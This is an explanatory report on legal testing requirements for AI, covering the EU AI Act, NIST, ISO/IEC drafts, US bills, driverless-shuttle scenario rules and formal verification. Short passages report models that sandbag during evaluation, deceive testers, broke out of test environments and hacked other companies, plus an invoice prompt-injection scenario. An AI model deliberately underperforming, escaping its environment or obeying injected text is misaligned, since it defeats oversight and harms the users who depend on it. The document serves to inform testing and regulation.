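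The company does not have to file its thresholds with anyone in advance. An inspector would have to rely on the technical documentation, which must include test logs and reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The company must keep these records for ten years. For most uses in Annex III, the company itself checks that it has met the requirements, so it is possible that no outsider will read the test reports until someone complains.

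Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The developer must state the level of accuracy and the metric in the instructions for use, but it chooses the metric, and that choice can determine the result. For example, if 90% of applicants are unsuitable, software that rejects everybody is 90% accurate. The article directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but contains none itself. It also requires protection, where appropriate, against manipulated training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. It does not require developers to try such attacks on their systems, though they could hardly show that the protection works without doing so.

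The Act uses "validation" in the narrow machine-learning sense, for data that helps a developer tune a trained system. It uses "testing data" for data used in an independent evaluation before release. A developer can therefore use both kinds of data without checking that the system meets its users' needs.

The Act, as reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, excludes research, testing and development of AI systems "prior to their being placed on the market", except for tests in real-world conditions. A developer can therefore choose how to run its laboratory tests, provided that it has adequate results on the day of release.

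### The postponement and the missing standards

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of duties would have started. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates.

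| Duty in the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 9 and 15, for uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 9 and 15, for products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |

The Act also exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. If the company releases its ranking software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may never have to run the tests.

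The amending regulation affects both who must test and when. Under its recitals, an AI component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Components that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not qualify. Because the developer determines the intended purpose, the developer's description of a component can influence whether Article 9 applies.

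The recitals attribute the postponement partly to the "delayed preparation of standards". The Act depends for its technical detail on harmonised standards, which CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a developer who follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the developer has met the requirements the standard covers. A developer may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

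In May 2023 the European Commission requested standards on ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy and robustness, by April 2025. The first draft went to public consultation in October 2025 and covered companies' quality management, not test methods. In July 2026 Data Protection Report still described the postponement as giving the standards committee time to publish. The EU also wants further standards that combine the AI Act with product laws, partly so that a lift manufacturer, for example, does not have to repeat tests and paperwork.

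The delay shows the danger of splitting a requirement between a law and a standard that does not exist yet. The ranking-software company knows that it must set thresholds, but has no official guidance on what thresholds are reasonable. The Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" itself if suitable standards fail to arrive. A drafter who relies on a future standard should include a similar fallback, or make the start date depend on the standard's publication.

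### Adversarial testing of general-purpose models

The Act is more specific about the most capable general-purpose models. It classes them as having "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this class. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to include adversarial testing. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people try to make a model do harm, for instance by disguising a request for malware as homework.

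Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching it. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The article does not explicitly require evaluation before release. A recital mentions evaluation of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", but recitals are not binding. Article 9 specifies the timing in the duty itself, and a drafter should do the same.

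The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Developers may choose to sign it and use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until harmonised standards exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

Signatories to the code's Safety and Security chapter commit to "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of each systemic risk. They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. The chapter's examples of suitable methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations, and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. They also include "model organisms", which are models that researchers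 deliberately train to have a bad trait, such as deceiving testers, so that they can study it.

Signatories may choose among these methods or use others, but their evaluations must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted. Wood and colleagues called for similar testing of automated driving.

The code is stricter about the quality of an evaluation than about its type. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, with the tools and effort a determined criminal might use, and must guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Their results must be reproducible and hold outside the test setting. Signatories also commit to having independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for a qualified evaluator and find none.

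The chapter's examples of evaluations don't include formal methods. It does mention techniques that provide "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", which could include mathematical proofs, but it lists them among possible safeguards, not evaluations.

Before release, a signatory must conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable and report its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is much like a safety case and has the same weakness as UL 4600, which is that the developer sets its own acceptance criteria.

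### Voluntary guidance from NIST

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Like SAE J3321, it imposes no obligations. NIST recommends demonstrating a system's performance under "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)" and mentions "rigorous simulation and in-domain testing" as practical approaches to safety. It also advises AI developers to draw on safety work in transportation and healthcare. But the framework does not grade methods by risk as ISO 26262 does, so the makers of a software agent could not use it to determine whether they need simulation.

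In its July 2024 supplement on generative AI, NIST warned that current tests before release may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting in which people will use the system. For example, a model that passes a bar exam written for humans may still give unreliable legal advice. NIST discusses red-teaming and field testing, the latter meaning structured studies of how people use and interpret a model's output. Field testing comes closer to validation than an exam does, because it can reveal that clients misread a correct answer.

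NIST has also started work on a general standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In July 2025 it released an outline for a "zero draft", an early text that it intends to pass to private standards bodies.

### ISO/IEC 42119-3

ISO/IEC 42119-3, a draft Technical Specification, is the closest document to a catalogue of methods for AI. It groups formal methods, simulation and evaluation under the name "V&V analysis" (ISO/IEC, 2025). Evaluation here means measuring a model statistically, comparing it with others on benchmarks, and checking whether people can understand the reasons for its behaviour.

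The draft has about seven pages on formal methods, mainly proof techniques for neural networks, and about three on simulation. It covers evaluation in one page of the main text and in all three annexes. One annex covers calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in each of a hundred answers, about ninety should be right.

The draft "does not specify a single V&V analysis approach" for all AI systems. An organisation "can" apply any of the three approaches, or a combination, depending on its requirements and the nature of the system. In ISO's drafting rules, "can" marks only a possibility, while "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. The draft recommends simulation for cyber-physical systems, which join software to physical machinery, as the shuttle and a surgical robot do, but makes no such recommendation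 for purely digital agents. It recommends simulation because conventional validation alone can leave risks in cyber-physical systems undiscovered.

The draft's vocabulary could mislead someone writing a law. Its overview clause states that V&V analysis "complements but does not involve testing". Driving the shuttle past dummies on a closed course and sending it into traffic both count as testing, so a law that required "V&V analysis in accordance with ISO/IEC 42119-3" would require neither. Since the organisation may choose among the approaches, a developer could claim to comply by running only a benchmark. The boundary between V&V analysis and testing is also unclear, because the draft's examples of evaluation include user acceptance testing.

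ISO/IEC want analysis as well as tests for several reasons. Developers have tested driverless cars among mostly human drivers, for instance, but as driverless cars become more common, traffic changes and the correct result of a test becomes harder to know in advance. AI systems can also react erratically to small changes in their input, and a software update can undermine earlier results. Analysis can suggest further test cases. The three approaches fit different stages of development. Engineers can use formal methods from early on, but they need a prototype before they can use simulation. All three can continue after release.

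Other documents cover the tests themselves, including Part 2 of the same series, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in November. Unlike Part 3, it contains requirements as well as guidance. It follows a risk-based approach, in which testers use a system's risks to identify suitable techniques.

Part 3 is still unfinished. National standards bodies voted on the final draft between 18 July and 12 September 2025, and ISO referred it back to the committee in October. On 6 February 2026, ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second final draft, numbered 42119-3.2, for formal approval. The American standards body ANSI still listed that draft as the most recent version in August, and as of December 2026 the standard does not seem to have been published.

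Publishing the document would change little for legislators, because a law that cited it would still be citing guidance. They would do better to take a method from it and write the obligation themselves, for example by requiring simulation for every AI system that controls a vehicle or a robot.

### Bills before the US Congress

Three proposals in Congress, none of them law, would give outsiders a larger role in testing. In all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up the evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, included a voluntary programme for testing models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

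The FRONTIER Act began as a House bill in July 2026 that included independent audits and ongoing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version relies on independent verification organisations for evaluations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three bills to type approval. It also relies on independent verification organisations.

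The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, so the evaluators would also need to examine how securely a company runs its tests.

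The bills differ mainly in who tests and who decides. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verifiers, defended this emphasis in a statement on the original FRONTIER Act, carried by Capitol Releases. He argued that AI moves too fast for legislators to write perfect rules and freeze them, and that a competitive market of verifiers would work better. He has a point about fixed lists of tests, but if verifiers compete for customers and share no minimum set of methods, a developer can hire the most lenient one.

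Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has acted without waiting for Congress and given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Which methods each text covers

The table sorts the existing texts by testing method and leaves out the bills and the unfinished European standards. "Controlled tests" includes benchmarks and red-teaming, and "trials in real use" counts only trials before general release.

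| Text | Formal methods | Simulation | Controlled tests | Trials in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Absent | Absent | Left to the developer | Absent |
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Absent | Absent | Testing required, kind unspecified | Mentioned |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Absent | Absent | Required, including adversarial testing | Absent |
| EU code of practice | Absent | Mentioned | Required of signatories | Absent |
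| NIST guidance | Absent | Mentioned | Recommended | Mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 (draft) | Mentioned | Recommended for cyber-physical systems | Mentioned | Mentioned |

Controlled tests are the only tests required anywhere, and adversarial testing is the only specific kind that a law in the table requires. None of the texts requires formal methods, simulation or a trial in real use. The fullest account of test methods is in a draft with no legal force, and the binding laws give the least detail about them.

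The breadth of these laws explains much of the gap. The UN's drafters could refer to a test track because every product in their scope is a road vehicle. The AI Act covers lifts, exam grading and job applications, and no single list of methods would suit all of them. A drafter covering a narrower range of products can demand more. For a software agent, a clause might read: "Before release, the developer shall carry out adversarial testing and simulated trials of the agent's intended tasks, against thresholds that it has given to the assessor before the tests begin." This wording keeps Article 9's rule that thresholds be set before testing, and lets the assessor verify that they were.

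## Choosing the situations to test and the pass marks

A developer who tests in simulation, on a track and in traffic still has to choose which situations to test and what counts as a pass. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) addresses both in unusual detail. It applies to driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, so it would cover the shuttle. Part 1 of its Annex III gives a short list of scenarios with parameters, which the manufacturer must use wherever they are relevant to the operational design domain (ODD). The manufacturer must generate the remaining scenarios itself and document its method.

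### From an operational design domain to a list of tests

The manufacturer starts with an inventory of the ODD: the road layout, the weather and light, the things that move, and any limits on how the vehicle operates. It then lists what each object might do and matches each event to the response it expects from the vehicle. The regulation gives examples, including these:

| Object | Event | Expected response |
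|---|---|---|
| Car in the next lane | Cuts in | Yield, decelerate, stop, follow |
| Oncoming car | Encroaches on the lane | Decelerate, stop, shift within the lane or out of it |
| Pedestrian | Crosses away from a crosswalk | Yield, decelerate, stop |
| Cyclist | Rides in the vehicle's lane | Yield, follow |
| Cyclist | Rides in a cycle lane | Shift within the lane |

The examples are incomplete. The regulation's list of objects includes animals, debris and shopping carts, but its table of responses has no row for any of them. The shuttle company would have to decide what the vehicle should do about a dog in the road.

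Next, the manufacturer sorts the scenarios into three categories. Nominal scenarios are foreseeable and uncritical, such as following a bus that slows down. Critical scenarios call for an emergency response. Under the regulation, they include very unlikely events and conditions such as heavy rain or low sun that dazzles the cameras. In failure scenarios, part of the vehicle or its driving system stops working. If the shuttle depends on a remote operator, its failure scenarios must include faults in the remote link.

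The scenarios can come from experts who reason systematically about hazards, or from recorded traffic. Both sources are incomplete, because experts don't imagine every hazard and some events don't happen while the cameras are running. The regulation partly allows for this, since the parameters of critical scenarios should cover reasonably foreseeable values even if no database contains them yet.

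A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as a car cutting in ahead of the shuttle. A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, for instance a speed difference of 5 to 30 km/h and a gap of 2 to 20 metres. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter, such as 20 km/h and 5 metres, and only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 concrete scenarios, so somebody has to choose which ones to run.

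Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, show one way to choose the tests. They described a cut-in by two parameters, the speed difference and the gap, and took realistic values from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. For each combination they calculated how hard the automated vehicle would have to brake to avoid a crash, and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked. They discarded the trivial combinations and those that required harder braking than any recorded driver had managed. From the rest they picked 46 tests, more of them difficult than easy, and ran each three times because both the software and the test system vary between runs. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, avoided a collision in all three runs of 32 tests and crashed at least once in each of the other 14.

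The choice of ranges matters as much as the choice of points within them, because a developer can make a test easy by keeping its range narrow. The regulation therefore requires evidence for the assumptions, such as crash records or data collected during development. Its own values deserve the same scrutiny, because it requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a cyclist who crosses in plain view at up to 15 km/h, and many people ride electric bikes faster than that. If a cyclist is riding faster and the vehicle can no longer avoid the collision, the vehicle may try to make the impact less severe instead, provided the manufacturer can show that this improves safety.

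An authority can write much of such a list without knowing how a particular vehicle works. ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), known as ISO 34502, presents this as an advantage of starting from scenarios, since the same analysis can serve different systems. But the approach neglects weaknesses peculiar to one system, such as a machine-learning algorithm that misclassifies certain objects. If the shuttle's detector has trouble with pale coats, the company will have to discover this by analysing the detector, then add the scenario itself.

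ISO 34502 covers only limited-access highways, so it does not apply to the shuttle's town centre. It also includes a notice that complying with it may involve using a patent, whose holder has offered to negotiate licences on reasonable terms. If legislators make the standard compulsory, companies may therefore have to obtain a licence.

### The EU cut-in rule, worked through

For a car that cuts in, the European Commission sets the pass mark with a formula. It uses the time to collision (TTC), which is the gap between the two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The automated vehicle must avoid a crash whenever the TTC at the moment of the cut-in is at least

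TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the speed difference in metres per second, β is the vehicle's maximum braking, ρ is the time it needs to start emergency braking, and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force.

The formula adds three distances. While the vehicle reacts, it closes in on the other car by vρ. While the brakes build up, it closes in by roughly vτ/2 more than it would with full braking from the start. It then closes in by another v²/(2β) as it slows to the other car's speed at full braking. Dividing the total by v gives a time.

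For most vehicles the regulation assumes β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s. A speed difference of 60 km/h is 16.7 m/s, so the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. If passengers are standing or unbelted, β falls to 2.4 m/s² and τ to 0.12 s. The threshold is then 3.47 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 3.63 seconds, or about 61 metres.

A higher threshold makes the test easier, because the duty to avoid the crash applies only above it. Suppose a car pulls in 5 metres ahead of the shuttle, which is travelling 20 km/h faster. With belted passengers, the threshold corresponds to about 4 metres, so the shuttle must avoid the crash. With standing passengers, it corresponds to about 7.3 metres, so a collision would not break the rule. The threshold is presumably higher for standing passengers because hard braking can throw them to the floor. But for pedestrians and cyclists,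 the regulation assumes braking of 6 m/s² even when passengers are standing.

The next table changes one assumption at a time, for a speed difference of 60 km/h.

| Assumption | Threshold | Effect on the pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Standard values | 1.64 s | |
| Braking of 3 m/s² instead of 6 | 3.03 s | Much easier |
| Reaction time of 1.15 s instead of 0.1 | 2.69 s | Much easier |
| Brake build-up of 0.6 s instead of 0.3 | 1.79 s | Slightly easier |

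The braking assumption matters most when the speed difference is large. At 10 km/h the threshold is only 0.48 seconds, and the two delays make up about half of it. No human driver could match the reaction time of 0.1 seconds, so here the regulation bases its requirement on what a machine can do.

The duty is also limited to cases where the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in, and timing starts once the intruder is more than 30 centimetres inside the lane. The formula assumes constant speeds, so a driver who cuts in and then brakes leaves the shuttle less room than the formula predicts.

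The vehicle must meet these thresholds "independently of environmental conditions", but the thresholds assume braking of 6 m/s², which tyres cannot deliver on packed snow. The shuttle company would probably have to exclude snow from the ODD or show that the vehicle can avoid a collision by steering instead.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that drive a car on motorway-type roads, uses nearly the same formula, but with a fixed allowance of 0.35 seconds instead of the EU's 0.25. At 60 km/h this gives 1.74 seconds, so the EU rule is stricter by about 1.7 metres of travel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is stricter still for automated valet parking, which must avoid all such collisions, whatever the TTC.

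Readers can check this pass mark with simple arithmetic and, if they disagree with it, point to the number they would change. Manufacturers may also depart from the regulation's parameters if they document their own assumptions and show that the vehicle remains free of unreasonable risk. Data from vehicles in service must support those assumptions, but a first product has no such data before release.

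### Fixed numbers, model drivers and human crash rates

The cut-in rule is an acceptance criterion, a threshold that a result must reach to count as a pass, set as a fixed number. The regulation also sets a fixed number for a pedestrian or cyclist who steps out from behind an obstacle, requiring the vehicle to cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. ISO also describes fixed limits on how often something may happen. For example, the perception software may have to pass on a wrongly perceived object less than once in a given number of hours, though ISO leaves the number of hours blank. Someone has to justify each fixed number, and a number chosen for one situation doesn't help set the number for another.

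A model of a competent and careful driver can set the pass mark for many situations. UN Regulation No. 157 uses such models to divide dangerous scenarios into preventable and unpreventable ones. If the simulated driver avoids a crash when another vehicle cuts in, the automated system should too. ISO 34502 gives this criterion as an example of a test objective. Using a driver model keeps developers from failing tests that nobody could pass, although the United Nations expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that a human could not.

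The result depends on how good the model driver is, and Regulation No. 157 offers two. The first begins to notice a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it treats the situation as dangerous only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. The second is designed to anticipate a collision and brake in proportion to the risk.

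In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. In each case, a car had cut in and a human driver had braked in time. The researchers replaced the human's braking in the recording with each model's response.

The first model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 cases in which it reacted, with a median delay of half a second. It crashed three times when the other car moved sideways quickly, because its reaction time stays the same however urgent the situation is. The second model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, and once it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

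An automated system could therefore match the first model and still hit cars that ordinary people avoid. The second model could class a crash as preventable when no sensible driver would have reacted in time, which would make the test too strict. The sample is small and includes only cut-ins that drivers handled by braking. It also excludes distracted drivers, which may have made the humans look better. But two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample was closer to average or worse than to "competent and careful". If so, a model of a careful driver should have done clearly better than these drivers. A drafter who wants to use a model driver should require its author to test it on near-crashes as well as routine traffic.

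The new UN rules use the phrase "competent and careful" without specifying a model of such a driver. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal for the official guidance, would have manufacturers explain how they determined that level of safety and allowed for national differences. They could use a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach. Two manufacturers could then pass against different reference drivers, so an assessor would have to judge the benchmark before judging the vehicle.

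The third option is to require that the vehicle does not increase risk compared with human driving. The EU regulation defines "unreasonable risk" this way, by comparison with manually driven vehicles in similar services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, taking account of crash data where they exist, and a figure for deaths per hour of operation is suggested in a footnote. This option comes closest to what the public cares about, but it is hard to measure before release because serious crashes are rare. An overall rate can also hide a change in who gets hurt, so a shuttle that halved injuries among passengers but doubled them among cyclists might still pass.

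The choice of comparison group also affects how strict the pass mark is. For the shuttle, a bus company's record in the town centre would probably be a tougher benchmark than the record of private cars, and "comparable transport services" seems to mean buses. A requirement should specify the group and set a separate limit on the risk to people outside the vehicle.

A standard can combine these criteria. Fixed numbers suit the few scenarios that every vehicle must handle, a tested driver model can help decide which generated scenarios are fair, and the overall comparison identifies a vehicle that passes each test but still crashes too often.

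### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a set that the tests have reached. The set might be a list of scenarios, the cells in a grid of speeds and gaps, pairs of conditions such as rain and a roundabout, or past crashes. For example, the 14 urban scenarios that Liu and colleagues tested represent 71.5% of all crashes in the ODD they chose.

A percentage like this depends on its denominator. If the shuttle company lists 200 scenarios and runs them all, it reaches 100%, even if the list omits a child on a scooter. It can also raise its coverage without running another test, by deleting untested scenarios or dividing a range of speeds into fewer cells. Crash records are a more independent denominator, but they mostly describe how human drivers crash, and an automated system may crash in other ways.

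Autoware.Universe, for example, passed all 40 traffic-signal tests on the list. But when Liu and colleagues let it drive about 3,500 laps in simulated town traffic, it stopped in the middle of a junction with a green light. Its prediction software ignored traffic lights, so it predicted that a car on the crossing road would drive through a red light. On a small roundabout, it got stuck when another car nudged into its path at one particular angle and distance. The researchers reported the fault, and the developers fixed it.

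The listed tests could also have missed both faults because they counted only collisions as failures. A vehicle that freezes on a roundabout without hitting anything would pass. The pass mark needs to include the expected response from the first step, such as yielding and then driving on.

Even within the list, testing selected points gives good coverage only if the results predict what would happen at nearby points. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes two properties that this requires. An autopilot is "rational" if passing a difficult test means that it would also pass easier ones. It is "determinate" if completing a manoeuvre from one state means that it would also complete it from every state along the way. Most of the eight open autopilots tested in the paper lacked these properties. If such a system passes at a time to collision (TTC) of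 1.7 seconds, it is not guaranteed to pass at 2.5 seconds, and a system that passes at every point on a test grid may still fail between them.

Li and colleagues also warn about tests that produce the wrong verdict. If a simulated car swerves in so late that no braking could help, even a good autopilot would fail. If the vehicle approaches a green light that it can pass without changing speed, even a reckless autopilot would pass. Both tests would still count towards coverage.

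Developers need a way to find scenarios that are missing from the list. ISO has an annex on random testing within set limits to find unknown critical scenarios, and simulated traffic like that of Liu and colleagues serves the same purpose. A clause could read: "The developer shall report coverage against a scenario list that the assessor may extend. It shall also run unscripted tests and add to the list every type of failure they reveal." Nobody can prove that the list is complete, but if unscripted tests keep revealing new types of failure, the assessor knows that scenarios are still missing.

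### Tasks, permissions and threat models for other AI

A software agent with one job can have something close to an ODD, because its developer can enforce limits through permissions. An agent that pays a company's suppliers might have access to one bank account and one mailbox, a limit of €500 per payment, and no way to add a new payee. These limits are easier to enforce than the shuttle's, since no weather can carry the agent outside them. The developer can then follow the same steps as a vehicle manufacturer:

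| Category | Situation | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | An invoice matches an order | Pay it |
| Critical | An invoice contains hidden text with new bank details | Ignore the text and alert the user |
| Failure | The bank's service times out after taking the money | Check before paying again |

Turning a logical scenario into concrete tests is harder. A tester can vary where the hidden text appears, how it is phrased and how long the agent has already been working. But phrasing can't be measured on a scale as speed can, and no physical law predicts how the agent will respond to a new wording. An agent that ignores ninety-nine versions of the text may obey the hundredth. A formula like the one for cut-ins seems impossible here, so the pass mark has to be a failure rate over many varied attempts. Some of those attempts should come from people trying to defeat the agent.

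A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. One partial substitute is a list of tasks that people are likely to give it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy, and experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. This resembles the competent and careful driver, with a real person in place of the model driver. The tasks are self-contained, so they do not show what happens when a client's request is muddled or changes halfway through. Because they are ordinary office work, they also do not cover deliberate misuse.

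For misuse and loss of control, developers start from the harm instead. A threat model describes who or what could cause a particular harm, through which steps, and where the AI system would make a difference. For a cyberattack, the steps might be finding a weakness in a company's software, writing code to exploit it and spreading through the network. A tester can measure how much the model helps with each step. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. A threat model, like the experts' list of traffic hazards, leaves out any route to harm that nobody thought of.

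Popular benchmarks can cover risks very unevenly. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues sorted about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU AI Act. More than half of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and none concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Specialised tests exist for some of these, such as the British government's *RepliBench* (2025) for self-replication. But a developer who ran only the popular benchmarks could report answers to every question in them and still have no evidence about loss of control.

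The three kinds of pass mark carry over as well, but the baseline for the last one can shift. Instead of comparing its model with human driving, a developer may compare it with what people can already do using existing tools, and argue that release adds little risk. If every developer uses its rivals' latest models as the baseline, each release can add a little risk and still pass, so the total risk can grow. The requirement should tie the baseline to a specific date or set of tools, and let only the assessor change it.

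A drafter can ask developers of agents and general-purpose models for the inventory that the EU asks of vehicle manufacturers: "The developer shall list the tasks, users, tools and permissions for which it claims the system is safe, and the threat models it has considered. It shall link each test to an item on the list and identify every item that has no test." The assessor should be able to add items, as with the scenario list for vehicles.

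## Requiring formal methods

Tests at selected points can miss failures between those points, as with the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every case in a stated range. But a developer can satisfy a clause that requires only "formal verification" by proving something trivial, so the clause needs to specify the property to be proved, the part of the system and the range of inputs.

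### From a property to a proof or a counterexample

The ISO/IEC draft on V&V analysis, 42119-3, breaks the use of formal methods into steps. The developer writes a property in mathematical form, builds a model of the system, and runs a tool that tries to prove that the model has the property. After release, the developer keeps checking that the real system behaves as specified.

Suppose the property is that the shuttle never moves with its doors open. Before a tool can use this property, an engineer has to decide what each word means, such as whether a door a centimetre ajar counts as open and whether rolling back on a hill counts as moving. The engineer might settle on "In every state the controller can reach, if the doors are not fully closed, the motor is off and the brake is on."

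The model lists the controller's possible states and the steps between them. The doors can be closed, opening, open or closing; the vehicle can be stopped or driving; and a passenger may or may not be pressing the door button, which makes 16 combinations. A model checker starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it has visited every state it can reach.

If one of those states breaks the property, the tool returns the path that led there, called a counterexample. The shuttle might be waiting at a stop with its doors closed when the departure timer runs out and a passenger presses the button in the same processor cycle. One part of the software starts the motor while another opens the doors. A tester could press the button a thousand times without hitting the right cycle. The engineer adds a rule that lets only one of the two commands through and runs the tool again.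 This time it visits every state without finding a violation, which proves the property for the model.

Someone still has to interpret the result. If a mechanical lock prevents the doors from opening while the motor runs but the model omits it, the counterexample can't happen on the real shuttle. It is worse for the model to omit a possible fault, such as a door sensor that sticks at "closed", because the real shuttle can then drive off with its doors open even though the proof is valid.

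The computation needed for model checking also grows quickly as variables are added. Thirty yes/no variables give more than a billion states. Tools can merge states whose differences don't affect the property being checked, but the method works best for software with a limited number of modes, such as door controls, communication protocols and the upper layers of a planner.

### Solvers and abstract interpretation

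Neural networks calculate with continuous numbers, so engineers mostly use other techniques for them. In solver-based verification, they write the network as a set of equations and add the negation of the property they hope to prove. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies all of these conditions. Any input it finds is a counterexample, and if it proves that none exists, the property holds.

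The difficulty comes from the network's neurons. A common type, the ReLU, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. The solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good solvers rule out most of them early, but ISO/IEC class the problem as NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Abstract interpretation avoids the search by following a whole range of inputs through the network at once. At each layer, the tool calculates a simple shape, such as a range for each neuron, that is certain to contain every value the neurons could take. This is much faster, but the shape usually also contains values that never occur.

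A formal method is sound if every property it reports as holding really holds. It is complete if it reports every property that holds. A sound but incomplete method sometimes fails to approve a safe system, which takes up the developer's time, but an unsound method can approve a dangerous one. According to ISO/IEC, abstract interpretation is sound but may be incomplete, while solver-based methods are typically complete but may be unsound in specific cases.

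### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with one input, x, and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x)

The input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.15. This is true because y is the distance between x and 0.5, which is at most 0.1.

The simplest form of abstract interpretation calculates a range for each neuron separately. Over the whole input range, x − 0.5 lies between −0.1 and 0.1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.1. The second neuron's output has the same range. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 0.2, which is too weak to prove the property. The bound is loose because separate ranges don't capture that the two neurons are never positive at the same time.

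Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem:

| Input range | First neuron | Second neuron | Upper limit for y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Together the two halves cover every input, so y never exceeds 0.1 and the property holds. The best current tools combine these steps, calculating limits quickly and splitting the problem wherever the limits are too loose. Each split can double the work, so a tool may run out of time on a large network.

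A solver would look for an input x that makes y exceed 0.15. For that, x would have to be above 0.65 or below 0.35. Both are outside the input range, so no counterexample exists. If the developer had claimed that y never exceeds 0.08, the solver could have returned x = 0.41 as a counterexample, since y is 0.09 there.

ISO/IEC suggest that when a solver reaches no verdict, the engineer should strengthen the condition on the inputs or the outputs and try again. This can be legitimate, but it can also change what the developer proves. If the developer in this example narrows the input range to between 0.45 and 0.55, the simple method gives y ≤ 0.1 without any splitting. The tool then reports success, although half of the original range is unproven. A requirement should fix the range before the developer runs the tool and make the developer report every undecided case.

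### A driving rule with a proof

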